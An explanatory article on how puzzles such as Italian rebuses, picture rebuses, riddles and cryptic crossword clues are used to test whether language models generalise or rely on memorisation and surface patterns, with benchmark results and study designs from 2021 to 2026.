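# Puzzles, riddles and wordplay as tests of whether language models generalise beyond surface patterns

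## What it means to generalise beyond surface patterns, and how a puzzle tests it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. The models can answer exam questions, translate and write code, but researchers disagree about whether they do so by applying rules of language and reasoning to new cases or by reproducing regularities and whole passages from the training text. Puzzles are one way to find out, because a solver who relies on a puzzle's surface features will often get it wrong. Research groups have tested models on rebuses, riddles, cryptic crossword clues, puns and problems from linguistics olympiads.

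In this field, generalisation means answering correctly on cases that differ from the training examples in ways that matter to the task. A model can also answer correctly through memorisation, because the answer or something close to it appeared in training. Or it can rely on a surface pattern, a regularity in wording, format or word frequency that predicts the answer without using the rule or meaning the question is about.

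### How a model learns to answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. The units are actually tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. When a word is a single token, the model does not receive its individual letters, which is a problem if the task is an anagram.

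*The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates training with the line "Mary had a little lamb". The model receives "Mary" and assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make "had" more probable next time. The model then receives "Mary had", and the process repeats. This first stage of training, called pretraining, covers billions or trillions of tokens. Each adjustment depends only on the probability the model gave the correct next token, so it strengthens whatever raised that probability, whether a rule of grammar or a stored nursery rhyme.

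A language model also answers questions by predicting the next word. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the probable next word is "Charles", and then "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by answers.

Developers then train the model further. Fine-tuning means training it on examples of one task. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images, and a puzzle researcher might use crossword clues with their solutions. Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, usually by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems in mathematics or logic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube"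 and explains away the clues that don't fit. The reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the riddle's lines and answers "coffee bean".

### Rule, pattern or memory

English verbs show two of the three routes to a right answer. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) point out in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* that a model can turn "jump" into "jumped" by rule but has to store the fact that "go" becomes "went". The rule would also give the past tense of a newly coined verb, while the stored form helps only with "go" and its close relatives.

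Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the third route in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They asked a model where Paris is located, and it answered "France". Then they kept the sequence of parts of speech but changed the other words to make a nonsense question, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The model still answered "France". Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had come to associate that sentence shape with questions about countries, so that the shape and the name were enough to produce the answer. The same association gives the correct answer to the sensible question, so that answer alone would not reveal the problem.

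Farné and colleagues also use a simple mathematical model to define the contrast between rule and memory precisely. Each training example is a list of numbers x with a label of plus or minus one. With probability 1 − ε the label follows a hidden rule (the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers in x), and with probability ε it is set by a coin toss. The learner isn't told which labels are random. Farné and colleagues measure two errors. The generalisation error is the share of mistakes on new inputs, where only the rule helps. The memorisation error is the share of mistakes on the training examples with random labels, which the learner can only memorise. A learner that had only stored its examples would have a memorisation error of zero but would do no better than guessing on new inputs. Testing on the training examples can't distinguish this learner from one that has also found the rule.

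Farné and colleagues treat good recall and good rule-learning as things a useful model needs together. A model that tried to derive the capital of France from first principles, for example, would be a poor one. Memorised answers and general rules can also exist in the same network and interfere with each other. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes experiments in which a network had already learned a general procedure for a type of addition, but sums it had memorised earlier still interfered with its answers. It is therefore often more useful to ask whether memory or a general rule produced the answers on a given set of items than to ask whether a model reasons or remembers overall.

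### Scores and abilities

Linguists have distinguished competence from performance since Noam Chomsky's work of 1965. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance as what the speaker does with that knowledge in actual use. More broadly, competence is what a system knows, and performance is how it does on a given test under given conditions. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who cheats and performs well without competence, and a student who knows the material but panics and performs badly. For models, they define competence as the capacity to meet the standard of a task under ideal conditions, rather than as knowledge. By that definition, a giant table of memorised sums has no competence at addition, because it can't be used to answer a sum outside the table.

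Like the panicking student, a model can fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure. The cause may be an auxiliary demand, which is something else the test requires. For example, a model asked to type "1" or "2" for the more grammatical of two sentences has to manage the numbering as well as the grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a single success or failure does not establish whether a model has a capacity, though scholars still argue over how far puzzle scores can show that it does or doesn't.

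Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, is the equivalent of cheating on an exam. A riddle is contaminated, for example, if the training text includes a web page that gives the riddle and its solution. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, imagine two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by thinking through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. Judging a model is harder because outsiders usually cannot inspect its training data. A paraphrased or translated copy of a question still counts as a leak, and software that searches for matching strings of words can miss it.

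### From an ordinary question to a puzzle

Researchers ordinarily test question answering by giving a model questions with known answers and reporting the percentage it gets right. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of MMLU, a set of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. One question describes a 32-year-old man with a sore shoulder, tenderness at a point on the upper arm bone, and pain when he lifts the arm sideways. The model has to pick which of four muscles is responsible. It would get the same mark whether it chose the correct answer, the supraspinatus, because that muscle attaches at the tender point and helps to raise the arm, because "supraspinatus" appears near "shoulder pain" in medical writing far more often than "latissimus dorsi" does, or because the question and its answer were in its training text.

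Compare a clue that Efrat, Shaham and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptonite*, work through: "One doesn't like shifting earth (5)". A cryptic crossword clue contains a definition of the answer and a piece of wordplay that yields the same answer, run together in a phrase that seems to be about something else. This one seems to be about a reluctant gardener. The solver has to

1. cut the phrase in the right place, with "One doesn't like" as the definition and "shifting earth" as the wordplay;
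2. take "shifting" as a signal to rearrange letters;
3. notice that "earth" has the five letters that the number in brackets calls for;
4. rearrange them into "hater", and check that a hater is one who doesn't like.

The natural reading of "shifting earth" leads away from the answer, because it brings to mind soil, spades and earthquakes. The steps also depend on each other, so splitting the clue in the wrong place at the start spoils every later step. Ordinary multi-step questions, by contrast, can often be answered without working through each step. "In what language did the author of *Don Quixote* write?" nominally requires identifying the author and then the language, but a model can answer it by linking the title directly to "Spanish". *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models handle multi-step questions, describes such shortcuts, along with cruder ones such as treating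 a calculation as if the order of its terms made no difference.

A puzzle can also restrict the form of its answer. Requiring a five-letter word made from five given letters rules out nearly every word that a vague sense of the topic might suggest. The same constraints make a correct solution easy to recognise. *PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles from an American radio programme because they are hard to solve but easy to verify. One asks for a seven-letter food whose first letter, moved to fifth place, leaves two words that mean the same. Finding the answer may take hours, but confirming that "brisket" becomes "risk" and "bet" takes a few seconds and no specialist knowledge, so a reader can also see where a model's attempt went wrong.

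Few kinds of puzzle have all of these features. Riddles rarely fix the number of letters, and an explanation of a pun may need a human judge. When the answer is a word or short phrase, researchers often score by exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) first remove differences in capitalisation and any spaces or punctuation around the answer, so "Hater." would count as "hater". Neither "hates" nor "a hater" would get credit, though rejecting "a hater" is harsh.

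### Making the explanations disagree

A model that answers riddles correctly may be working them out or recalling them. Both explanations predict a high score on famous riddles, so getting nine out of ten right doesn't favour either one. A result E supports explanation A over explanation B by the factor P(E | A) / P(E | B), which is 1 when both make the result equally likely. Adding more famous riddles doesn't help, because a hundred factors of 1 still multiply to 1. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need items on which they predict different scores. A test built from such items is called a probe, and it is designed to show how a system reaches its answers as well as how many it gets right.

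The simplest probe is a matched pair, two test items with nearly identical wording but different correct answers. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) built an experiment from such pairs in *The Riddle Riddle*. In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which involves no trick because Monday is three days after Friday. A solver that responds to surface wording will answer that Friday is the horse both times, while one that responds to the content will change its answer. Topic, phrasing and length are nearly the same in both items, so they cannot easily account for a difference in scores.

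### Three designs

Researchers build such tests in three main ways. The most obvious is to use new items, which they write themselves or take from a source published after the model's training ended, such as this Sunday's radio puzzle for a model that finished training last month. At first, no model can have memorised the solutions, but as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) observes, copies of a new test soon spread across code repositories, forums and other datasets, and from there into the next round of training text. A new item can also follow an old template. A riddle written yesterday in the form "what has teeth but cannot bite" still resembles many others on the web. Angulo and colleagues count this as a separate form of contamination, which keeping the test secret does not prevent. Success on new items is therefore good evidence that a model did not recall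 a particular answer, but much weaker evidence that it did not rely on a surface pattern.

Another approach is to alter familiar puzzles. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed a number or a condition in well-known logic puzzles, so that the kind of reasoning stayed the same but the well-known answer became wrong. A model that relies on recall should give the old answer, so that error is more informative than other wrong answers. The changes need care, because an altered puzzle can have a second valid answer that its author didn't intend. When a model found one, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote the puzzle. Angulo and colleagues recommend that researchers finalise their alterations before any scoring and report results on the original and altered puzzles side by side. They regard a gap larger than chance as evidence, but not proof, that the model relies on the template.

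The last design withholds answers from training. It suits experiments in which researchers fine-tune a model themselves and so control what it is trained on. Randomly dividing crossword clues is not enough because many clues with the same answer are paraphrases of one another, as Efrat and colleagues found. A fine-tuned model could match a test clue to a paraphrase in the training set and copy its answer. Efrat and colleagues therefore used a disjoint split, in which no answer appears in both the training and test sets. For example, all clues answered by "hater" go in the same set. The split controls only the researchers' own training. A model may already have been trained on the withheld answers if its pretraining text included old crossword pages. Nobody outside the company can make such a split for a commercial model whose training data is undisclosed.

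## Rebuses in words and pictures

A rebus encodes a word or phrase in pictures, letters and their position on the page. In an English puzzle book, the word "WATER" curving downwards stands for "waterfall". Italian puzzle magazines have a stricter variety that dates back to the nineteenth century. In *Non Verbis, Sed Rebus*, Sarti, Caselli and colleagues (2024) took more than 80,000 of these from a large archive, turned them into text for language models to solve, and fine-tuned a small model on most of them. They knew every word in the fine-tuning set, so they could compare the model's results on puzzles containing only those words with its results on puzzles containing a new one. This is a milder version of the disjoint split that Efrat and colleagues used for crossword clues.

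### How an Italian rebus works

One puzzle from the magazine *Settimana Enigmistica* is a drawing with a few letters on it. From left to right, the solver finds the letter M, a pair of wings, the letter N, some cones, a dog and the letters NIA. In Italian, wings are *ali*, cones are *coni* and a dog is *cane*. Writing everything down in order gives what Italian solvers call the first pass:

M + ali + N + coni + cane + NIA

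The solver then removes the spaces, leaving the sixteen letters *malinconicanenia*, and divides them in new places. A key gives the lengths of the words in the solution, here 11 and 5, so the solution is "malinconica nenia", a melancholic lullaby. The new division splits *cane* ("dog"), with *ca* ending the first word and *ne* starting the second.

The archive had first passes and solutions but no drawings, so Sarti and colleagues replaced each pictured word with a crossword definition. The dog became "Barks and bites" and the cones became "Used for eating ice cream". The bird's wings became "Two attacking footballers", because *ali* means both wings and wingers. A model receives a line of loose letters and bracketed definitions, plus the key, so the task requires no image input.

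The solver has to find the word behind each definition, copy the words and loose letters in the right order, and re-cut the resulting string into words of the lengths given in the key. Finding the words depends on stored facts, because a solver can't deduce from the rules of rebuses that the Italian word for the thing that barks and bites is *cane*. Copying is a procedure that works on any string. Re-cutting mostly is too, although the solver has to recognise the new words. A model that receives whole words as single tokens also has to recover their letters.

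### Scores at each step

Sarti and colleagues collected about 223,000 rebuses from Eureka5, an online archive of Italian puzzles. They kept the 83,157 whose first-pass words all had a definition in a collection of Italian crossword clues. They held back 2,000 of these for testing and used the other 81,000 or so to fine-tune Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which was small even in 2024. Four far larger general models had no such training and were given only five worked examples in the prompt. The researchers had all five models write out the steps in order so that they could score each step separately.

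| Model | Definitions solved | Whole first pass correct | Solution words of the right length | Whole solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 70B | 22% | 4% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 28% | 4% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 15% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 28% | 83% | 24% |
| Phi-3 Mini, fine-tuned | 84% | 56% | 86% | 51% |

Most errors start with the definitions. A puzzle has about three on average, and one wrong word is usually enough to make every later step wrong.

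The general models also tended to abandon the letters. One test puzzle has the solution "Sappiate che la sbadataggine provoca danni", or "know that carelessness causes harm", and the key 8 3 2 12 7 5. GPT-4o solved two of the six definitions and then proposed "Spettacolo che fa sognare ogni sera", "a show that makes you dream every evening". This is good Italian and probably a likelier sentence than the real solution, but "spettacolo" has ten letters where the key specifies eight, and "sognare" has seven where it specifies twelve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the lengths more often, sometimes by inventing a word, such as "marenamente" where another puzzle needed eleven letters. A system trained to predict the next word might well favour a likely sentence, which in a rebus leads it away from the answer.

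*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), a joint evaluation of four open models, contains an even clearer case. The first pass "P re LEV arco NT ante" should become "prelevar contante", "to withdraw cash". LLaMA-3.1 70B found all three missing words but wrote "Per levar antenne", "for removing antennas". It solved 1% of the puzzles, the best result among the four models, two of which had training aimed at Italian.

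In one version of that test, the prompt also gave the length of each missing word. Sarti and colleagues had suggested that stating the constraints more explicitly might help, because some of Claude's wrong words fit their definitions. For something with serrated leaves, for example, Claude answered "ortica" (nettle) when the correct word was "salice" (willow). With the lengths in the prompt, 49% of LLaMA-3.1 70B's words had the right length, up from 42%, but the model didn't solve more definitions. Length wouldn't have distinguished "ortica" from "salice", since both have six letters. A solver can only choose between them using the phrase that forms later in the puzzle. A person would go back and change the word, but the prompt's format had the models settle the definitions first, which may have kept them from solving some puzzles.

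### Familiar and unfamiliar words

The fine-tuned Phi-3 Mini scored 51%, more than twice the best score of any general model, although it is a fraction of their size. To find out why, Sarti and colleagues divided the 2,000 test puzzles into 1,061 whose first-pass words all appeared in the fine-tuning set and 939 with at least one first-pass word that did not.

| Model | Solved, all words familiar | Solved, at least one word new |
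|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27% | 22% |
| Phi-3 Mini, fine-tuned | 82% | 16% |

The general models hadn't trained on this set, so their small drop suggests that the second group was only slightly harder in itself, and difficulty can't be the main reason for Phi-3 Mini's collapse. The scores for single words support this. In the second group, Phi-3 Mini still found 96% of the familiar words but only 20% of the new ones, while GPT-4o found 44% of the new words and Claude 54%. Phi-3 Mini was also more accurate on words that occurred more often in fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.44), but the general models showed no such relationship.

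The willow puzzle is one of the 939. The word "salice" (willow) was new to Phi-3 Mini, which gave the non-word "aro" instead. The correct solution was "Studentessa liceale di Legnano" (a high-school student from the town of Legnano), but Phi-3 Mini wrote "Studentesaro aledile gi nanano".

Sarti and colleagues conclude that memorisation is the main reason for the fine-tuned model's success. This seems right for the definitions, which don't seem to carry over to new words, but their figures suggest that the model also learned a procedure for re-cutting letters that partly carries over to new strings. Phi-3 Mini produced a fully correct first pass for 89% of the familiar puzzles and 18% of those containing a new word, and a correct solution for 82% and 16%. In both groups, it had about nine correct solutions for every ten correct first passes, so once it had the right letters, it usually cut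 them correctly. This ratio is only approximate, because a model can reach the solution from a slightly faulty first pass. (Phi-3 Mini once wrote "genii" for "geni" and still got "allucinogeni".) The model also did worse on solution words that were missing from the fine-tuning set. Even in the familiar group, it got 63% of those right, against 92% of the rest.

It may be unfair to hold the definitions against the model, since any solver has to have learned the word for a willow at some point, and a model with 3.8 billion parameters has room for fewer such facts than GPT-4o. But given the split, we can't infer a general skill at Italian rebuses from the 51% score, because the model's result on a new puzzle would depend heavily on whether the puzzle's words were in the fine-tuning set.

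The split is less informative about the general models. Their even scores show only that this fine-tuning set made no difference to them. Eureka5 is a public website, so its rebuses may have been in the pretraining text of GPT-4o or Claude. The two models solved 11% and 24% of the puzzles, so they can't have recalled many solutions, but the experiment can't separate the puzzles they worked out from any they remembered. Sarti and colleagues also caution that they tried only one prompt template and one fine-tuned model, which they tuned by training a small add-on instead of the whole network. None of the models in either Italian test was a reasoning model, so these 2024 scores are a poor guide to what models can do now.

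### Picture rebuses

Many newer models accept images as well as text, so researchers can give them the puzzle as a person would see it. *REBUS* (Gritsevskiy, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) presents 333 original puzzles. One shows a forest and a bowl of gumbo with the letter O subtracted, which makes "forest gumb", for the film *Forrest Gump*. GPT-4V, the best model in the first round, solved 24%, and GPT-4o, added in a revised version of the paper, solved 42%. Seven paid participants, who could search the web but had at most five minutes per puzzle, solved 82%. Of the 28 hardest puzzles, GPT-4o solved two (7%) and the participants solved 54%.

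A lack of local knowledge explains some of the gap. Almost 28% of the answers are towns in Massachusetts, and others are stations on Boston's transit system. But a lack of knowledge doesn't explain all of it. The prompt names the category, and most models did answer film puzzles with a film, but 12 of the 16 models solved none of them.

Gritsevskiy and colleagues also found that correct answers often came with wrong explanations. In one puzzle, a photograph of the actress Sharon Stone is labelled "-6.35kg", the weight of one British stone. Taking Stone away leaves Sharon, a town in Massachusetts. GPT-4V declined to identify the woman, then assumed that her name was a common one "such as 'Sharon'" and gave the right answer. It can't have reached the answer that way, so a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of whether it followed the clues.

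In *Puzzled by Puzzles*, Lee, Ge and colleagues (2025) labelled 432 English picture rebuses by the kinds of cue they rely on. The three best models were all reasoning models, led by OpenAI's o3 with 55% by exact match; GPT-4o scored 19%. Expert human solvers scored 76%, and non-experts, some of them not native speakers, scored between 16% and 37%. The table gives results by cue; a puzzle can appear in more than one row.

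| Cue | Puzzles | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting or arithmetic | 18 | 78% | 67% | 28% |
| Text turned or upside down | 14 | 71% | 71% | 43% |
| A symbol in place of a word ("4" for "for") | 35 | 63% | 66% | 29% |
| Position of the elements | 97 | 51% | 43% | 23% |
| Sound-alikes and puns | 78 | 50% | 42% | 17% |
| Hidden, repeated or overlapping letters | 62 | 44% | 44% | 16% |
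| Size, colour or style of the type | 43 | 42% | 33% | 26% |
| Visual metaphors and cultural references | 23 | 35% | 35% | 13% |
| Something missing or crossed out | 12 | 33% | 25% | 17% |

Several of these groups are tiny. In the last row, o3's 33% is four puzzles out of twelve. However, Movva (2025), in *Reasoning Riddles*, found the same weakness with a different collection of 221 puzzles. Her three models, o3 and two versions of Claude, averaged 23% on puzzles about absence and 77% on those that combine visual elements into a phrase. (They also did worse as a puzzle combined more kinds of cue, falling from 70% with one kind to 42% with three.)

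*Hidden Meanings in Plain Sight* (Kasaei, Marioriyad et al., 2026) includes a puzzle that shows why a missing element might be such a difficult clue. The picture contains the numbers 0, 2, 3 and so on, next to the word "BLAME". The answer is "No one to blame", because the sequence has no 1. Someone could describe everything visible in the picture without mentioning the missing 1. A solver that works by association can use only the word "blame" and some numbers.

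Association can be enough to solve a surprising number of other puzzles. Lee and colleagues also tested matching models, which don't write answers but score how well a picture and a phrase go together. The best of them ranked the right answer first out of all 432 for 32% of the puzzles, while guessing would succeed about once in 432 tries. It had no opportunity to sound anything out or test a hypothesis. Many of the pictures contain words, and an answer that shares a word with its picture should be easy to match.

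A model can solve a multiple-choice rebus by association, which is a reason to distrust the format. COLUMBUS, a set of about 1,000 automatically generated puzzles, offers four answers for each, so a model only has to associate the puzzle more strongly with the right answer than with the three wrong ones. Lee and colleagues also object that the puzzles all come from 18 fixed rules and so tend to repeat the same structures, which a model could learn as patterns.

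### What the newest scores cover

The lowest scores come from RebusBench, the set that contains "No one to blame". The best model gave the exact answer to 8.08% of its 1,164 puzzles. Kasaei and colleagues conclude that making models larger helps little with this kind of puzzle. But they tested only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (LLaVA-1.5, InternVL 3.5, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3) and left commercial models to future work.

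RebusBench takes some of its puzzles from ESL Vault, the website that also supplied the puzzles for Lee and colleagues. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 3% on the earlier set and 5% to 6% on RebusBench, so the two sets are probably about equally hard. Since o3 had already solved 55% of the earlier set in 2025, this suggests that a stronger model would have scored much higher on RebusBench, and that a score under 10% mostly reflects the abilities of small open models rather than the limits of the technology.

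In *AhaPro*, published in November 2026, Guo, Qin and colleagues tested eleven newer models on 400 picture rebuses, 300 in Chinese and 100 in English, after removing many of the easy ones.

| Model | Solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 57.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47.8% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 41.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 36.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% |
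| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 14.2% |

These results are not a reliable ranking of the models. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3 with their built-in reasoning turned off, and Gemini 3.5 Flash at its minimal setting. They asked for step-by-step reasoning in the answer instead, but GPT-5.6 Sol wrote only about 100 characters per puzzle, while Kimi K3 wrote about 19,000. They also counted a missing final answer as wrong. Doubao 2.1 Pro lost ten percentage points on 40 puzzles where it reached the right answer in its reasoning but didn't return a final answer.

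The best score in the newest test is 57% on a deliberately hard set, but the table doesn't include the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. How well the strongest models of late 2026 would do with reasoning turned on is still unknown, so the results don't show whether picture rebuses are beyond them or whether they have mastered them.

Guo and colleagues mainly studied how models revise their answers. In one puzzle, the letters M and A sit inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash began with "man in the moon", a stock rebus phrase that sounds a little like "M and A in E". Then it sounded out the letters again, got "M-A-in-E", and answered "Maine". But when a model identified a conflict between a clue and its answer, it failed to make a useful correction in 33% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

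One possible cause is that models return to their first reading because it is written in their reasoning. To test this, Guo and colleagues deleted the reasoning of two Qwen models up to the point where each had noticed a conflict, leaving the picture and a summary of the evidence. Qwen 3.7 Plus then kept its wrong answer in 15 of 60 cases, down from 34 with its reasoning intact, and Qwen 3.8 Max in 4 of 44, down from 21. So the earlier text did make the models more likely to keep their first reading. But when they gave up a wrong answer, they rarely found the right one. Correct answers rose only from 6 to 11 and from 5 to 7, which could be chance, and the restart also made some right answers wrong.

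### Eyesight or language

A model that misses the slice cut from the word "CAKE" can't arrive at "slice of cake", however good its English is. Picture rebuses therefore also require visual perception, and errors in perception could account for some of the low scores. They can't fully explain the failures on rebuses in general, because the models of 2024 failed most of the Italian ones even when they were presented as text. To measure how much perception matters in picture rebuses, researchers have given models the content of the picture as text.

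Lee and colleagues replaced each picture with a caption written by GPT-4o, which was told to be detailed and not to guess the answer. With captions, o4-mini's score fell from 48% to 41% and GPT-4o's from 19% to 16%. The scores of two smaller models hardly changed. So o4-mini didn't need to see the picture to solve most of the puzzles it normally solved.

The puzzles the model failed are harder to interpret. If poor perception were the problem, accurate descriptions should have helped, and overall the captions didn't. But the captions were limited by GPT-4o's own perception, and a caption writer who doesn't know the answer can easily leave out the odd spacing or colour on which the puzzle depends. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap between models and expert solvers mainly to weak reasoning rather than perception, but the caption test can't establish that. They themselves suggest that reasoning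 models may lose more without the picture because they can no longer refer back to it.

Guo and colleagues improved on the experiment by keeping the picture and adding a short list of facts about it, prepared with a model's help and then reviewed. For one Chinese puzzle, the facts were that the picture contains a large black character 步 ("step"), with a yellow star at its lower right and long curved lines trailing behind the star. This fits the idiom *dà bù liú xīng*, literally "big step, shooting star", which describes someone walking with great strides. In a third condition, the prompt also included a hint about how the puzzle worked, such as that the size and number of the elements might matter. Three models tried the same 100 puzzles in each condition.

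| Model | Picture only | Picture and facts | Picture, facts and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 47% | 61% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 63% | 73% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 55% | 53% |

The facts helped all three models, by 10 to 16 points, although the gain for Qwen 3.8 Max is of borderline statistical significance. With the facts, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 of the 61 puzzles it had failed from the picture alone, Qwen 3.7 Plus solved 20 of 53, and Qwen 3.8 Max solved 17 of 37. So about a third to a half of each model's failures disappeared when it no longer had to rely on its own reading of the picture.

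These proportions probably overstate how much perception matters. Some answers change between runs by chance, and each model also failed between four and seven puzzles that it had previously solved. The lists of facts also give away part of the solution, because someone has to decide that the lines behind the star are worth mentioning, and picking out the relevant detail is part of solving a rebus. On the other hand, a list of facts can still omit something. All three models also ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so the proportions may not hold for a model that reasons at length.

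Even when given the contents of each picture, the models failed between 27 and 45 of the 100 puzzles. Also telling them what kind of trick to look for changed their scores by only +5, +1 and −2 points. Lee and colleagues similarly found that naming the skills each puzzle required raised GPT-4o's and o4-mini's scores by about two points each. If a model has both the picture's contents and the type of trick but still can't find the phrase, the more likely causes are that it can't apply the trick or lacks the idiom.

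## Cryptic crosswords from 2021 to 2026

A cryptic crossword clue, like an Italian rebus, gives the solver pieces of words to assemble, but it needs no picture. A rebus shows which parts are letters and which are definitions, while a cryptic clue such as "One doesn't like shifting earth" reads as an ordinary phrase and doesn't mark its parts. In 2021, a model trained on almost half a million clues solved fewer than one in ten clues whose answers were new to it. In October 2026, a system built from commercial models solved every puzzle at the main British tournament, faster than any human competitor.

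### How a clue works

Chatterjee (2026), in *DARMOK*, introduces the form with a clue for a word that runs down the grid: "Note invested in aluminium raised capital (4)". The definition is "capital", and the other words are the wordplay:

1. "Note" stands for MI, as in do, re, mi.
2. "Aluminium" stands for its chemical symbol, AL.
3. "Invested in" is an instruction to put MI inside AL, which makes AMIL.
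4. "Raised" is an instruction to turn the letters upwards, since the word runs down the grid. AMIL becomes LIMA, the capital of Peru.

Read naturally, the clue is about raising money through the aluminium market. "Note" means a promissory note, "invested" and "raised" describe what happens to money, and "capital" is the money itself. Each word makes the financial sense of the others more likely. The solver needs a different sense of almost every word. The definition nearly always comes first or last, but no punctuation separates it from the wordplay.

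The definition alone wouldn't identify the answer, because Rome, Oslo and Doha are also four-letter capitals. Only LIMA fits both the definition and the wordplay, so a solver who has worked out both can be sure of it without help from the rest of the grid.

Setters use about fifteen main types of clue. The table shows five common operations. The hidden-word and homophone clues come from Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar's *Are LLMs Good Cryptic Crossword Solvers?* (2024), and Chatterjee explains the other three.

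| Operation | Clue | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram | "Ropes tied tight and put down again (9)" | "Tight" (drunk) signals that the letters of "ropes tied" are out of order. They make REDEPOSIT, "put down again". |
| Container | "Faint but persistent echo, winding along gorges? (8)" | SNAKING ("winding along") gorges on E ("echo" in the radio alphabet), making SNEAKING, as in a sneaking suspicion. |
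| Reversal | "Soldiers occupy a position around river (4)" | OR (other ranks, or soldiers) and BE ("occupy a position") turn around to make EBRO, a river in Spain. |
| Hidden word | "Confront them in the tobacco store (6)" | ACCOST, "confront", is inside "tobacco store". |
| Homophone | "Sounds like a couple to scale down (4)" | PARE, "scale down", sounds like "pair". |

Harder clues combine several operations, as the LIMA clue does with a container and a reversal.

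### Half a million training clues

For Cryptonite, Efrat and colleagues collected 523,114 clues from *The Times* and *The Telegraph* and fine-tuned T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, on 90% of them. T5 solved 7.6% of the test clues by exact match when no answer appeared in both the training and test sets, and 56.2% when the clues were divided at random. A rule-based solver, which doesn't learn from training clues, solved 8.6% of the first test set and 8.4% of the second, so the random test clues weren't easier. T5 was also more likely to solve a clue the more often its answer had appeared in training. Most of the 56.2% therefore came from having seen the answers in training.

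Rozner, Potts and Mahowald (2021), in *Decrypting Cryptic Crosswords*, ran a similar experiment with 142,380 clues from *The Guardian*. They noticed that a disjoint split still leaves the model something to copy. If "abdicate" is a training answer and "abdicates" a test answer, a model can get the second by adapting the first. They therefore compared three splits:

- A random split stops the model from recalling a clue it has already seen word for word, but it can still copy the answer to a similar clue.
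- A disjoint split rules out copying a whole answer, but the model can still adapt a related word.
- A word-initial split keeps all answers with the same first two letters on the same side, which also rules out adapting most plurals, verb forms and alternative spellings.

The table gives the share of clues for which each program's best guess of the right length was correct.

| Solver | Random split | Disjoint split | Word-initial split |
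|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the answers to similar clues | 6.0% | – | 0.0% |
| Hand-written rules | 7.2% | – | 7.4% |
| T5, fine-tuned on clues | 16.0% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| T5, with preparatory training | 21.5% | – | 6.1% |

The copying program can only give answers from the training set, so it scores zero when none of the test answers appear there. T5 lost about four-fifths of its score when it could no longer copy answers, and two-thirds of the rest when it could no longer adapt related words. The hand-written rules did as well as before.

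Rozner and colleagues also trained T5 on unscrambling alone, such as turning "etalp" into "petal". It scored 64% with a random split but only 4% with a word-initial split. Producing unfamiliar strings was not the problem, since T5 could learn to copy them perfectly. It seems to have learned to match jumbled letters to words it had been trained to produce, rather than to unscramble words in general.

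T5 did make some use of the letters, though. The researchers took anagram clues that contained a first name, such as "Confused, Bret makes a language model (4)", whose answer is BERT. In one version they jumbled the name, changing "Bret" to "Treb", which kept the same letters and answer. In another they replaced it with a different name of the same length, such as "John", which left the definition intact but made the wordplay useless. T5 solved 33% of the original clues, 25% with the jumbled name and 7% with the different name. If it had relied only on the definition, the different name would hardly have lowered its score.

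The preparatory training in the table's last row used ordinary American crossword clues, some with a scrambled answer attached. Rozner and colleagues also tried it on Cryptonite, after repeating the original experiment and getting somewhat different results. The training raised T5-Large's score on the disjoint split from 10.9% to 19.9%. On the random split, the score was 53.2% without the training and 52.1% with it, so testing only on a random split would not have shown the improvement.

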